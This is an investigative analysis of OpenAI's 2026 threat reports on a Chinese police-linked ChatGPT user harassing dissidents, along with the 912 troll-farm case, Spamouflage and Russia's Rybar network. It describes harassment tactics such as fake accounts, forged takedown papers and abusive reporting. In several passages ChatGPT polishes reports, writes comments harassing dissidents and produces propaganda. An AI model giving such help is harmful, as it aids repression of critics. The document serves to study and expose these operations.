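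Forged legal documents can trick companies into identifying users as well as removing posts. Krebs on Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported in November 2024 that the FBI had warned of criminals using hacked police email accounts to send American technology companies fake subpoenas and requests for customer data. Revealing an anonymous dissident's name would do far more damage than deleting a post. According to OpenAI's account, the user did not claim to have tried this.

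The known forgers of court orders were mostly people and companies protecting their reputations, and they mainly targeted a search engine. Their successes show that the tactic can work, but not that a Chinese police unit used it or that a social media platform would have been as easy to fool.

### Pressure inside China

The user repeatedly stressed the importance of combining online and offline operations, especially against critics in China. OpenAI gave three examples. In the first, the authorities arrested and interrogated a young woman on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Taiwan News reported as fact that she had posted it. OpenAI did not say whether she had, how the police connected her with the account or what happened to her afterwards.

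In the second, the user described how officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters about the suspect in their home town. OpenAI's use of "might" suggests that the user was describing a method, not something officers had already done.

Police in China do not need to impersonate anyone. If an officer tells an employer that a worker is a criminal, the employer has little means of checking and good reason not to argue. A critic could lose a job or a home without any charge or trial, leaving no court record for a journalist or lawyer to find later.

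In the third example, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were authentic. The posters presumably frightened the family, and the pictures would make it look as though old neighbours had turned against the critic.

This would be hard to expose through open-source investigation even if someone found the pictures. Investigators often verify a photograph by working out where and when it was taken. These would pass that check, because the posters did hang on that street and the deception was about who had put them up.

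The first and third examples fit what other dissidents have described. Police summoned followers of Li Ying and asked about his X account, and officials repeatedly visited his parents. As with the American cases, these accounts make the user's claims believable but don't identify the woman, the critic or the officers. The claims about China need fewer assumptions than the claim about immigration officials, because Chinese police could do all of this openly in their own jurisdiction, with little fear of punishment.

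### Who has the records

Most of these claims are uncheckable only for the public. Particular people and institutions could confirm or refute them:

| Claim | Who may have evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Fake immigration officials | The dissident, phone and email companies, DHS | Whether anyone made contact, and whether it was a real officer |
| Forged court papers | The platform, the county court | What the papers demanded, and whether the case existed |
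| Arrest over a tweet | The woman, Chinese police | Whether the interrogation took place, and on what grounds |
| False accusations | Employers, landlords | Who contacted them, and what they heard |
| Staged posters | Relatives, neighbours, platforms that hosted the photographs | Who put the posters up, and which accounts spread the pictures |

The FBI may also have a report from the dissident. It runs a website for victims of transnational repression, and Axios' *FBI seeks victims of China's overseas pressure campaign* (2023) describes its use of Mandarin-language Facebook advertisements to find people around Philadelphia who had been harassed by Chinese government agents. But a dissident who believed the immigration officials were genuine would have had no reason to report them as impostors, and might have been afraid to contact any federal agency.

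If DHS knew the dissident's name, it could still check whether one of its own officers had made contact. That could rule out the possibility that the user's colleagues took credit for a real warning.

The court papers would be easier to trace. Google may send details of the legal notices it receives to Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, and Volokh used case numbers from the archive to find the court records. Researchers could search it the same way for county court orders against posts by Chinese dissidents. If the platform did not share its notices with Lumen, only its own staff could look for the orders. OpenAI did not say whether it had asked any platform about the papers or knew which one had received them.

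The Chinese police have the official records and no incentive to release them. The woman, the relatives and the landlords could speak to a journalist, but at considerable risk, and OpenAI's report gives no names that would help a journalist find them.

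## What court filings and platform takedowns had already shown

The FBI had obtained internal records from a Chinese police unit nearly three years before OpenAI's report. On 17 April 2023 American prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint against 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's national police. In the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the chief federal prosecutor in Brooklyn called their task force "a troll farm". The task force, officially called the "912 Special Project Working Group", allegedly used thousands of fake accounts to harass Chinese dissidents and spread propaganda. According to The Strategist's *CCP's increasingly sophisticated cyber-enabled influence operation* (2023), this was the first time such activity had been definitively and publicly attributed to a specific Chinese government agency.

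Prosecutors accused the officers of conspiring to transmit foreign threats and commit interstate harassment, according to The Record's *DOJ charges 34 with operating Chinese gov't troll farm that harassed dissidents*. The prosecutors believed all 34 lived in China. No arrest or trial has become publicly known since, so the charges remain allegations. China's foreign ministry rejected them as a manipulation of facts.

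### Inside the 912 group

The group worked in offices of the Beijing city police, with dozens of laptops and beds for round-the-clock work, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Stars and Stripes (2023). SC Media's *DoJ* reports that four to ten officers worked each shift. *China is using the world's largest known online disinformation operation*, by O'Sullivan, Devine and Gordon, cites an FBI agent's affidavit that the wider operation appeared to involve "hundreds" of officers across the country.

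In *The Chinese Ministry of Public Security as an External Influence Agency*, Goto and Seto (2025) used the complaint to work out where the officers came from. Some belonged to ministry bureaus responsible for political exiles, criminal investigations and internet security, and others to the Beijing police. More than 15 provinces and other jurisdictions had also sent officers.

MPS headquarters chose the topics, and the group's leaders turned them into "taskings". In May 2022, for example, the leaders told members to use the second anniversary of George Floyd's death to draw attention to police brutality and racism in the United States. An account the group controlled then posted repeatedly about Floyd.

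New members received a written guide to running fake accounts. They were to register with a temporary email address, change the profile picture, install a translation tool, and translate and post articles from approved websites. They also had to check for replies daily and answer them so that the account would not appear to be "flooding" the platform.

The group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several fake personas without platforms or other users noticing. This is the best available evidence of what a Chinese police unit might reward. It supports the view that such units value activity over persuasion, since a fake account can go unnoticed because nobody reads it. Bloomberg found that one of the accounts in the complaint had no followers and was still online after prosecutors announced the charges.

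Under a standing order from headquarters, members harassed a well-known critic whose description closely matches the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui. They monitored his accounts daily, sent death threats and demanded that American authorities arrest him. According to the complaint, the operation also targeted dissidents' relatives in China and put one dissident's father under house arrest.

Members also disrupted video meetings. They posted threats in the chat during a commemoration of the Tiananmen Square massacre and drowned out a meeting on countering communism with loud music and screams. Chen Pokong, a New York activist who says he hosted a meeting described in the complaint, told CNN he was ejected from it.

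OpenAI's February 2026 summary of the charges states that the officers had "hacked into livestreams". Most of what the Justice Department's press release describes required only a meeting link, although the removal of the host suggests that somebody had taken control of the meeting. The complaint therefore supports the user's claim of disrupting online events better than the claim of hacking them. OpenAI's summary also mentions attempts to recruit sympathetic influencers, which the user's operation later claimed to have done in Japan.

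### The quality of the proof

Much of the published evidence comes from the group's own files, including orders, the training guide, personnel and procurement records, chat messages and photographs of officers at work. It is stronger than OpenAI's paraphrases of the status reports because the FBI named the accused and reproduced some of the documents. In the Floyd example, prosecutors also connected an order to posts from an account they attributed to the group.

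However, a complaint needs to show only probable cause for an arrest, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors also chose which records to present, and no defence lawyer has challenged their authenticity or translation. The press release does not explain how the FBI obtained the records.

### The employee at a video-meeting company

On the same day, prosecutors unsealed new charges over meetings on the American video platform Zoom, which they call "Company-1". The Justice Department's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged* describes Julien Jin, an employee in China, as the company's main contact with Chinese police and intelligence services. Prosecutors had first charged Jin in December 2020, and they now added six MPS officers, two officials from China's internet regulator and one civilian. All ten were at large at the time, and no trial is publicly known.

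From 2018, Jin and the others allegedly tried to stop a New York dissident's meetings. Jin identified the accounts connected with the dissident, had the meetings moved to a server with known delays, and later worked to block the accounts. In May and June 2020, Jin and others allegedly fabricated evidence of misconduct so that the company's American staff would shut down meetings about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

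The fabricated evidence in the Zoom case is the closest precedent for the false complaints described in the status reports. Some of those complaints supposedly included AI-generated screenshots. But Jin worked at Zoom, knew how it handled complaints, and could act on its systems directly. The user's colleagues apparently had to persuade platforms from outside, so the Zoom case doesn't show that their complaints would have worked.

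OpenAI's summary of the allegations against Chinese officers includes the recruitment of a security engineer at a Western communications company. That detail appears to come from the Zoom case, not the 912 complaint, although OpenAI presents the two together.

### Spamouflage from 2019 to 2023

Companies had been tracking Spamouflage for years before anyone publicly linked it to the police. In August 2019 Twitter removed a large set of accounts linked to the Chinese state and published more than 3.5 million of their tweets. Graphika traced the activity to YouTube and described a network that padded its political posts with TikTok videos and landscape photographs. Graphika named the network "Spamouflage Dragon" that September.

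The Spamouflage network kept operating after repeated removals. Google reported in January 2023 that it had disrupted 50,000 instances of the network's activity on YouTube and its blogging and advertising services, according to FDD (2024).

Meta published the most detailed account that August. In *Adversarial Threat Report*, Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) announced that Meta had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Facebook pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts. They also found the network on more than 50 other platforms and forums, and called it the largest known operation of its kind. Their investigation began with public reports about the harassment of a human-rights group, almost certainly Safeguard Defenders, in late 2022.

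About 560,000 accounts followed the pages, but most were probably fake. The operators seem to have bought many pages from spammers in countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh, and often didn't change them. One page that had advertised lingerie in Chinese suddenly began posting in English about riots in Kazakhstan.

Meta had good evidence that a single organisation was supplying the accounts. Clusters operated from places hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers, which hide where a connection comes from. Hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" comments, sometimes with a serial number still attached, as if someone had copied them from a numbered list. Each cluster was active in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, Beijing time, with breaks for lunch and supper.

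None of this shows that the operators worked for the police, since employees of a marketing company also take lunch breaks. On police involvement, Meta reported only "links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" and did not describe the links. OpenAI used almost the same phrase for the ChatGPT user in 2026, also without publishing its reasons. The wording may be similar because Nimmo worked on both investigations.

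Meta's findings make some of the user's other claims easier to believe. As Facebook's systems caught more accounts, the operators turned to smaller sites and posted links to those sites on larger platforms. This could explain how the user's unit posted on over 200 Western platforms, although Meta found the network on far fewer. Meta had also seen the network's cartoons on Pixiv and accounts that likely belonged to it on Blogspot, two of the sites where OpenAI later found posts against Takaichi.

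The same articles appeared repeatedly, sometimes with the Chinese headline above the English text and vice versa. Meta suggested that the operators might simply have been meeting a production quota.

### Whether the 912 group ran Spamouflage

The complaint against the 34 officers does not mention Spamouflage, and researchers have expressed different levels of confidence that the two are connected. In August 2023, Jack Stubbs of Graphika told The Record that his company had found only limited connections in public material and had low confidence in them. By November, a Meta spokesperson had told CNN that the activity in the complaint was part of Spamouflage. FDD credits Meta's researchers and Rolling Stone reporter Adam Rawnsley with finding overlapping content in Meta's report and the complaint. Thomas wrote more cautiously in Lawfare that Spamouflage was "thought to be linked" to the officers.

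Meta's judgement probably deserves the most weight because the complaint describes Facebook accounts whose login records Meta could examine. But the 912 group could have been one of several teams contributing to Spamouflage, so the user's connection to revealscum.com, a Spamouflage website, doesn't show that the user belonged to the 912 group. OpenAI has not claimed that it does. The user also wrote about a provincial team, while the 912 group had its headquarters in Beijing.

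### Contractors and newer accounts

More recent evidence shows that Chinese police can buy much of this work. Leaked documents from February 2024 and an American indictment unsealed in March 2025 exposed i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. According to the indictment, i-Soon worked with at least 43 police or state-security bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. Goto and Seto counted 32 contracts in one leaked list, 18 of them classified as public security. The company also supplied the police with tools for influence operations, with functions for hacking Twitter accounts.

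Another leak exposed GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ohlberg reports that the company was experimenting with systems that create and spread comments, reposts and likes without human operators. Researchers found that the fake accounts in its files were still at an early stage. GoLaxy claims that DeepSeek's products have improved its monitoring of public opinion. This makes the user's claim to have tried DeepSeek more plausible, but the user could have been repeating a common sales pitch.

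Spamouflage was still active in the autumn of 2026. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026) describes three sets of Spamouflage-linked accounts that posed as American voters before the midterm elections. Tang's *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that one account with more than 200,000 followers presented itself as a Philippine culture blog. Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it.

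Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also tracks the network, told Tang that it is bad at imitating Americans and more effective at suppressing information, often by harassing the Chinese diaspora. China's embassy in Washington denied any interference in American elections.

### Old and new tactics

Most of the tactics in the status reports have a precedent in these sources or in the targets' own accounts:

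| Tactic in the status reports | Earlier evidence | What the status reports add |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts that insult dissidents | 912 complaint, Meta's takedown | Further named targets |
| Burying critical posts under irrelevant ones | Posts about the 2022 Winter Olympics | Little |
| Lookalike accounts | Safeguard Defenders, Jiajun Qiu | Opening them on Bluesky before the real person joins |
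| Complaints with fabricated evidence | Zoom case | AI-generated screenshots |
| Disrupting online events | 912 complaint, Zoom case | Little |
| Recruiting influencers | 912 complaint, as summarised by OpenAI | An attempt in Japan |
| Pressure on relatives | 912 complaint, Li Ying | Staged posters |
| Attacks on foreign politicians | Meta's takedown | A plan written before the campaign began |
| Posing as US immigration officials | None | The whole tactic |
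| Forged US court papers | None | The whole tactic |

Before the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, human-rights groups promoted the hashtag #GenocideGames to draw attention to China's detention of Uyghurs. Accounts that Linvill attributes to Spamouflage then added the hashtag to tweets about unrelated subjects. According to Linvill, this buried the activists' posts, so fewer people saw them.

Jiajun Qiu, an academic who fled China and now lives in Virginia, showed CNN that searching for his name on X could bring up dozens of accounts impersonating him. He had also received an anonymous message saying he would be arrested for breaking Chinese law. That message is the nearest precedent for the fake immigration officials, although they claimed to act for the US government.

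The overlap makes the user's reports more credible as a description of police work, but it is weaker evidence that the user had inside knowledge, because the 912 complaint had been public since April 2023. Someone inventing status reports could have copied many of the tactics from it.

### The spread across provinces

The user mentioned teams in other provinces equivalent to the 300 operators in their own. Several sources support the idea that police across China do such work. One is the complaint, which gives evidence that more than 15 provinces and other jurisdictions sent officers to the 912 project.

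A leaked order provides similar evidence from outside the American court case. China Digital Times (2023) published the order, dated 24 March 2023, in which the MPS's internet-security bureau planned to bring more than 40 online investigators and data specialists from across the country to Beijing for a month-long "special reconnaissance operation" against hostile online forces abroad. The website's editors believe the order is authentic and confirmed that 11 of the people listed were cyber-police officers from various localities. The operation was due to start on 27 March, three weeks before prosecutors unsealed the 912 complaint.

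Sending officers to Beijing is different from keeping a permanent team in each province. Meta's evidence is closer to the user's claim because the company found groups that seemed to work from their own offices in many parts of China. None of these sources confirms the figure of 300 or shows how large the other teams were.

It is also unclear how much freedom the provinces had. The 912 group took its topics from headquarters, and Meta's clusters received their content from a central source. But in October 2025 the ChatGPT user tried to design a campaign against Takaichi, which suggests that local officers could at least decide how to carry out an order. Goto and Seto found that local police bureaus had considerable autonomy in hacking and hired their own contractors for it. Prosecutors alleged that city police had also acted abroad, with police in Fuzhou giving the instructions to set up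 the Manhattan police station.

### Which sources are independent

The Justice Department's press release, the news articles about the 912 group, and Goto and Seto's account of the group all rely on the same FBI investigation, so together they count as one piece of evidence about the group.

The research on Spamouflage overlaps in a different way, through a shared author. Before joining OpenAI, Nimmo co-wrote the 2019 Graphika report that named the network and Meta's 2023 report. That experience is useful, but if Nimmo had wrongly grouped unrelated accounts together in 2019, the mistake could have carried over into the later work. Google's and Twitter's removals are a partial check because those companies had their own data.

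The link between revealscum.com and the police also depends on unpublished evidence from two companies, OpenAI's about the website and Meta's about the network. Meta published its conclusion four months after the 912 complaint and did not say whether the complaint had influenced that conclusion.

The i-Soon leak, the leaked MPS order and the Chinese procurement records that Ohlberg used have separate origins. The accounts of Safeguard Defenders and Li Ying do too, although Meta and OpenAI both used public reports about harassment as leads. Even without the ChatGPT user's word, these sources give good reason to believe that Chinese police monitor and harass critics abroad.

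None of these sources identifies the user. OpenAI could compare any names in the status reports, including the name of the security official the user quoted, with the names of the 34 defendants and the personnel records in the complaint. It has not said whether it did.

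## What ChatGPT did and did not contribute

ChatGPT seems to have played a small part in the operations the user described. It edited status reports but refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. According to OpenAI, the posts, cartoons and videos that investigators found online did not appear to come from its models.

OpenAI is vaguer about the editing than about the refusal. It writes that the user "used ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports", so ChatGPT must have edited at least some of them. For the report on the Takaichi campaign, OpenAI says only that the user asked ChatGPT to polish the text. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* states that ChatGPT did so. This is likely, since OpenAI mentioned one refusal and is unlikely to have left out another.

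One set of the user's prompts was more like a manual than a report, describing ways to trigger platforms' automated enforcement so that dissidents would lose their accounts. OpenAI did not say what the user wanted done with this text or what ChatGPT replied. If ChatGPT improved it, it helped with more than office writing, because a clearer guide to abusive reporting is easier for colleagues to follow.

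OpenAI also did not explain how it checked whether its models had made the online content. In other cases in the same report, it found ChatGPT's text on public sites, sometimes word for word. In the "Trolling Stone" case, it recognised an article even though somebody had removed the em-dashes, apparently to hide that a machine had written it. Heavier rewriting might prevent such a match, and the user's colleagues could have had ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI never connected to the case. Investigators also couldn't check posts that platforms had already deleted.

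### The "cyberattack" headlines

Some websites misreported the campaign as hacking. The headline of *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks*, which HEAL Security reposted from another site, is wrong about both the hackers and the attacks. VPNCentral made much the same mistake. The user's term, "cyber special operations", probably misled them, since it sounds like hacking but mostly meant posting, complaining and intimidation. The text of HEAL Security's article describes fake accounts and a fake obituary, and correctly reports that ChatGPT refused to help with the plan.

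CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's report cites no case of anyone using ChatGPT directly for offensive hacking. An OpenAI official told reporters that the company knew of no automated attacks carried out with ChatGPT, but that several investigations were still open. In the Chinese case, the closest link to hacking is that the status reports mentioned hacking dissidents' livestreams, and ChatGPT may have edited that text.

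CyberScoop also pointed out that Chinese hackers had reportedly used at least one other American model for heavily automated attacks on businesses and governments. It probably meant Claude, since Anthropic, Claude's developer, had disclosed such a campaign in November 2025. A reader who remembered that campaign could easily have confused it with the one in OpenAI's report.

### The models the user said were running locally

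The user's updates described AI at work in monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal documentation. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with three models by name:

- **DeepSeek-R1** is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It reasons through a problem in writing before it gives an answer.
- **Qwen2.5** is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, first released in September 2024. The smallest run on a laptop and the largest need a powerful server.
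- **YOLOv8** is an image-recognition model that the Western company Ultralytics released in 2023. It finds objects such as people and cars in pictures or video and marks where they are. It cannot write or translate.

OpenAI did not say which model did which job. The language models could have helped with all five jobs if the material was text. YOLOv8 is useful only for monitoring and perhaps profiling. For instance, someone could train it to spot a particular banner or logo and run it on thousands of protest photographs.

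None of the three tools makes images, so if Pixiv correctly labeled some of the anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated, those cartoons came from another tool that OpenAI did not identify.

OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had tried these models. The claim is easy to believe, because anyone can download them and OpenAI had earlier caught users in China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media and writing phishing emails. But "experimented with" is a modest claim. OpenAI's summary says the updates refer to "systematic use" of AI, but an office that had tried three models on a few tasks could describe itself that way to its superiors.

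The user's behaviour is a reason to doubt that the province's local models were working well. Internal documentation was supposedly one of their uses, yet this user took the considerable risk of sending confidential police paperwork to an American company's servers to have it polished. The local models may have written worse prose, or the user may not have had access to them.

OpenAI wrote only that the campaign against Takaichi appeared to have gone ahead without OpenAI's model. Some press reports went further. Axios reported that the campaign had gone ahead "likely using locally hosted Chinese AI models, according to OpenAI", and CyberScoop thought it likely that the group had prepared it with a different model. An organisation with hundreds of staff could also have planned it without any AI, particularly since the user had already drafted the six-part plan before asking ChatGPT to improve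 it.

### What the refusal achieved

ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign, which was under way about two weeks later, and there is no evidence that the refusal delayed its start.

The refusal may have made the campaign a little worse. ChatGPT could have caught the awkward Japanese in the first hashtag, or the Chinese title on a Japanese meme, in seconds. It might have helped even this user, because a request to correct a Japanese phrase looks harmless if it doesn't mention the plan, but the user may have been reluctant to ask after the refusal. Still, better Japanese probably would not have made a campaign run from brand-new accounts succeed. In the Rybar case, too, reach seemed to depend more on who posted a text than on how it was written.

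The user could also have used an open-weight model, since even ones that were already old in October 2025 could suggest ways to criticise a politician. Such a model may also refuse, but its users can retrain it or pick another one. A refusal by ChatGPT hinders a user more when the task needs abilities that only the newest closed models have.

OpenAI lost no evidence about the plan by refusing, because the user had already typed it in. Investigators found the public posts through the hashtag in the status report, which they had only because the user came back. If the refusal had driven the user away, OpenAI would have had a weak case, with only a proposal and no way to find out whether anyone had carried it out. OpenAI has not suggested that it kept the account open to gather more evidence, so the user's return was probably luck.

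### Whether ChatGPT should have polished the report

There is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT refusing to help with a smear campaign and then editing a status report on it, although the two look inconsistent. By the time someone writes a status report, the posts are online, and improving the wording does the target no further harm. An exile who wanted a leaked copy translated would submit the same text, and a model that refused to process descriptions of repression would fail the people who most need to read them. OpenAI did not say whether both requests were made in the same conversation, so ChatGPT may not have had access to the first one.

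A local model would also have polished the report, but nobody at OpenAI would have seen it. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it focused on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model. On that view, an individual reply matters less than whether someone eventually notices what the account is doing and closes it.

The argument against editing these reports is that a persuasive one can win a unit more money, more staff or permission to repeat a campaign. Some reports also contain methods, and editing those is not very different from helping with a plan. In June 2026, OpenAI described a work report by another group of Chinese users that covered how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and separate their activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Users had asked ChatGPT to generate, polish and edit such reports, and OpenAI mentioned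 no refusal.

The argument about evidence holds only if someone at OpenAI notices the activity. The user's reports covered operations going back years, and OpenAI did not say how many of the reports ChatGPT edited before investigators noticed. Until then, ChatGPT was helping the user without any benefit to the dissidents.

A sensible rule for which edits ChatGPT makes would depend on what the edited text enables someone to do. Correcting the grammar of a post count is close to harmless, but clarifying instructions for getting dissidents banned is not, and ChatGPT could refuse to do that without knowing anything about the user's employer. OpenAI can let the model help with low-risk edits and rely on its reviewers to spot misuse, but then it has to act quickly when they do.

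Publishing the case doesn't seem to have done much so far to stop operators from drafting internal reports with ChatGPT, though it might have warned other officials that OpenAI may read them. Axios listed the effect of the publicity as something to watch. OpenAI's October 2026 report on a Russian and an Iranian operation had a section headed "Internal reporting" for each. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators drafted internal reports with ChatGPT and that their latest known article dated from that same month. The Russians used it to prepare reports for their superiors, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). These operators either had not heard about the Chinese case or thought the convenience was worth the risk.

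### The two Chinese clusters of June 2026

Other Chinese operators did use ChatGPT to make propaganda. In the report that OpenAI published on 10 June 2026, it described two clusters of accounts, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". OpenAI found their ChatGPT-made posts and images on X, which it had not managed to do for the police-linked user:

| Task | Police-linked user | Data Center Bandwagon | Tech and Tariffs |
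|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and images | None found | Comments and comic strips about electricity prices | Comments and political cartoons about US tariffs and technology |
| Work reports | Edited | Requests to write and edit them | Requests to edit them |
| Attacks on dissidents | Described in reports | Personal attacks on Li Ying refused | Comments harassing dissidents generated |
| Other help | Plan against Takaichi refused | Requests for code to automate logins and manage interactions | General advice on storing data for a monitoring system |

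The people running the data centre cluster worked partly from real news. They took a regional newspaper's reporting on a power grid operator's auctions, asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the rising prices, and blamed data centres for the cost to ordinary households. They also used ChatGPT for routine tasks such as extracting usernames and formatting data for worksheets. Those running the tariff cluster asked for short, casual comments in bulk, with character limits, and specified that their cartoons should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping.

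In June, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying for the data centre cluster, but it wrote comments harassing Chinese dissidents for the tariff cluster. OpenAI did not quote either set of requests. The tariff cluster may have worded its requests more mildly or left out names. If so, the refusals protected a well-known dissident better than obscure ones.

The tariff cluster also asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them, analyse their videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but, according to OpenAI, no ideas for collecting it. Advice on storage is easy to find elsewhere, so the answer probably helped little, though a company that wanted to avoid assisting police surveillance might have preferred a refusal.

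Even with access to ChatGPT, the June operators drew little or no visible reaction to most of their posts, as in the campaign against Takaichi. The earlier Chinese operation "Sneer Review" had a similar result. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), it used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game and then an article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash.

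OpenAI called it ironic that the June operators used American AI to attack American AI, and said it could not determine why they did so. The only planning request in the February report concerned Takaichi, though a loosely worded sentence in the June report could suggest that the February user had tried to plan the harassment of dissidents with ChatGPT.

### Whether AI changed the operations

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lyngaas that the February report showed China "actively employing AI tools to enhance information operations". He said competition between the United States and China over AI extended beyond the most advanced models to how the Chinese government runs its surveillance and propaganda day to day.

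The point about daily running fits the case well, since the user mostly wanted ChatGPT to do routine office work. The word "enhance" is harder to support, because Lyngaas noted that other tools had generated much of the network's content, and OpenAI did not establish that AI had made any of the operations more effective.

CyberScoop wrote that in most of the threat report's cases, the people misusing AI were still experimenting and used it in limited ways to amplify what they already did. It compared this with findings that Google had published earlier in February 2026. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in October, writing that the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Nimmo had already told NPR that for such operations "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes", according to Engadget's *Foreign propagandists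 continue using ChatGPT in influence campaigns*.

A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 illustrates how little of the work may depend on AI. Its operators used ChatGPT to promote a fake research institute on social media, but the website meant to make the institute credible relied on copying, a much older method. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of them under the wrong author's name.

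Horowitz and the more sceptical observers could both be right, because Horowitz was mainly talking about adoption and they were talking about results. They might still disagree about whether easier work eventually leads to better results. The Iranian operation gives some reason to think it does. It used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Inventing journalists is an old trick, but good English helps when an editor has to accept the article. It helps less with a meme from a new account, which doesn't need an editor's approval but goes unseen.

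AI may make the most difference to the Chinese police in monitoring and profiling. Three hundred people can post many insults without it, but they can't read everything that thousands of critics write or watch every video they upload. A system like the one users in the tariff cluster asked about could do much of that, and would let the police follow people they now ignore for lack of staff. The user claimed that AI was already doing some of this work on local machines, where OpenAI can't check.

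## Operation Fish Food: the Russian Rybar network in the same report

OpenAI named the Russian operation "Fish Food" because the network behind it, Rybar, takes its name from a Russian word for fisherman. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's sentences to public posts with visible view counts, which give partial evidence of what AI-written propaganda achieves. The report has no such evidence for the Chinese operations, because OpenAI found none of ChatGPT's writing in the posts it matched to them.

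### Rybar

Rybar began in 2018 as a niche military blog on the messaging app Telegram, mostly about Syria and other Middle Eastern conflicts. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it became one of the most influential pro-Kremlin sources of battlefield maps and commentary, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025). Its founders were anonymous until November 2022, when the Russian outlet The Bell identified them as Mikhail Zvinchuk, a former Arabic translator and press service employee at the defence ministry, and Denis Shchukin, a Moscow programmer. The main channel has about 1.4 million subscribers by OpenAI's count. Britain's foreign secretary said Rybar has affiliates in 28 languages, according to AFP's *Britain sanctions Russian, Chinese entities over disinfo, cyber threats* (2025).

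Officially, Rybar is funded by donations. The Bell found that it had also taken money in 2020 and 2021 from the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm behind the rival rallies in Houston. DFRLab reports that Rybar has about 40 employees and a monthly budget of 4 million roubles ($47,900), or 48 million a year. But IStories (2024), a Russian investigative outlet, found that the founders' company, Rybar LLC, had revenue of only 18.7 million roubles in 2023, the year they registered it. Either the company handled only part of the money or the two figures cover different periods.

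Several governments have acted against Rybar. The European Union sanctioned Zvinchuk in 2023 for spreading disinformation and for belonging to Vladimir Putin's working group on military mobilisation. In October 2024 the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about Rybar and nine people it accused of trying to influence the American election, Fortune (2024) reported. The department also said Rybar received funding from Rostec, a Russian state arms conglomerate. Zvinchuk denied interfering in the election, according to Business Insider.

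Britain sanctioned Zvinchuk and the company in December 2025. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) alleges that Putin's administration partly coordinates Rybar, and that Rybar works with members of the Russian intelligence services and uses "AI-driven content" to react quickly to events. The government published little evidence for these claims and cautioned that some of its analysis came from open sources, which other information might contradict.

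Ten more people were sanctioned in July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. They included Shchukin, who had changed his surname to Vulf, and Zvinchuk's wife Valeria. The job titles in The Insider's *UK sanctions staff of Russian pro-war channel Rybar* are typical of a media company and include creative director, head of video and head of foreign-language resources.

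Some of Rybar's people worked outside Russia. Meduza's *Czech journalists expose Europe-based staff of Rybar, a pro-war Russian Telegram channel* (2026) describes representatives who regularly interviewed European politicians and experts. In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Texty reported, in *У Чорногорії затримали засновника російського Z-каналу «Рыбарь» полковника ГРУ Звінчука*, that Montenegro had detained five members of the network, including the Zvinchuks. In the headline, Texty calls Zvinchuk a colonel in Russian military intelligence, a much stronger claim than the British allegation.

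### From prompt to post

The users mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for text in several languages, notably Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the text appeared on Rybar's website and social media accounts. One user also made promotional videos for Rybar with Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

The main user also asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments in English. OpenAI found exact matches for many of them on X and Telegram, posted by accounts that declared no connection to Rybar and appeared to come from different parts of the world. In one batch of Telegram posts, the second quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third. The same user had produced all four posts, but readers would have seen four channels picking up each other's points.

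OpenAI could not establish how the comments got from ChatGPT to these accounts. There are at least three plausible routes:

- **Rybar ran the accounts itself.** American officials had accused it of doing this with TEXASvsUSA, an X account that stirred up anger about migrants at the Texas border.
- **Rybar paid the owners.** The research group Reset Tech found that Africa-based accounts for hire had promoted REST Media, a news site with ties to Rybar.
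- **Sympathetic influencers took the material.** gnidaproject, in *Disinformation update*, noticed that a network of influencers who spread the work of another Russian operation, Storm-1516, had begun promoting REST Media too.

The accounts sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not written. This is slightly more likely if the accounts' owners were hired or sympathetic, since they would have had other suppliers or opinions of their own, but Rybar's staff could also have written some posts by hand. Different accounts may have received the text in different ways.

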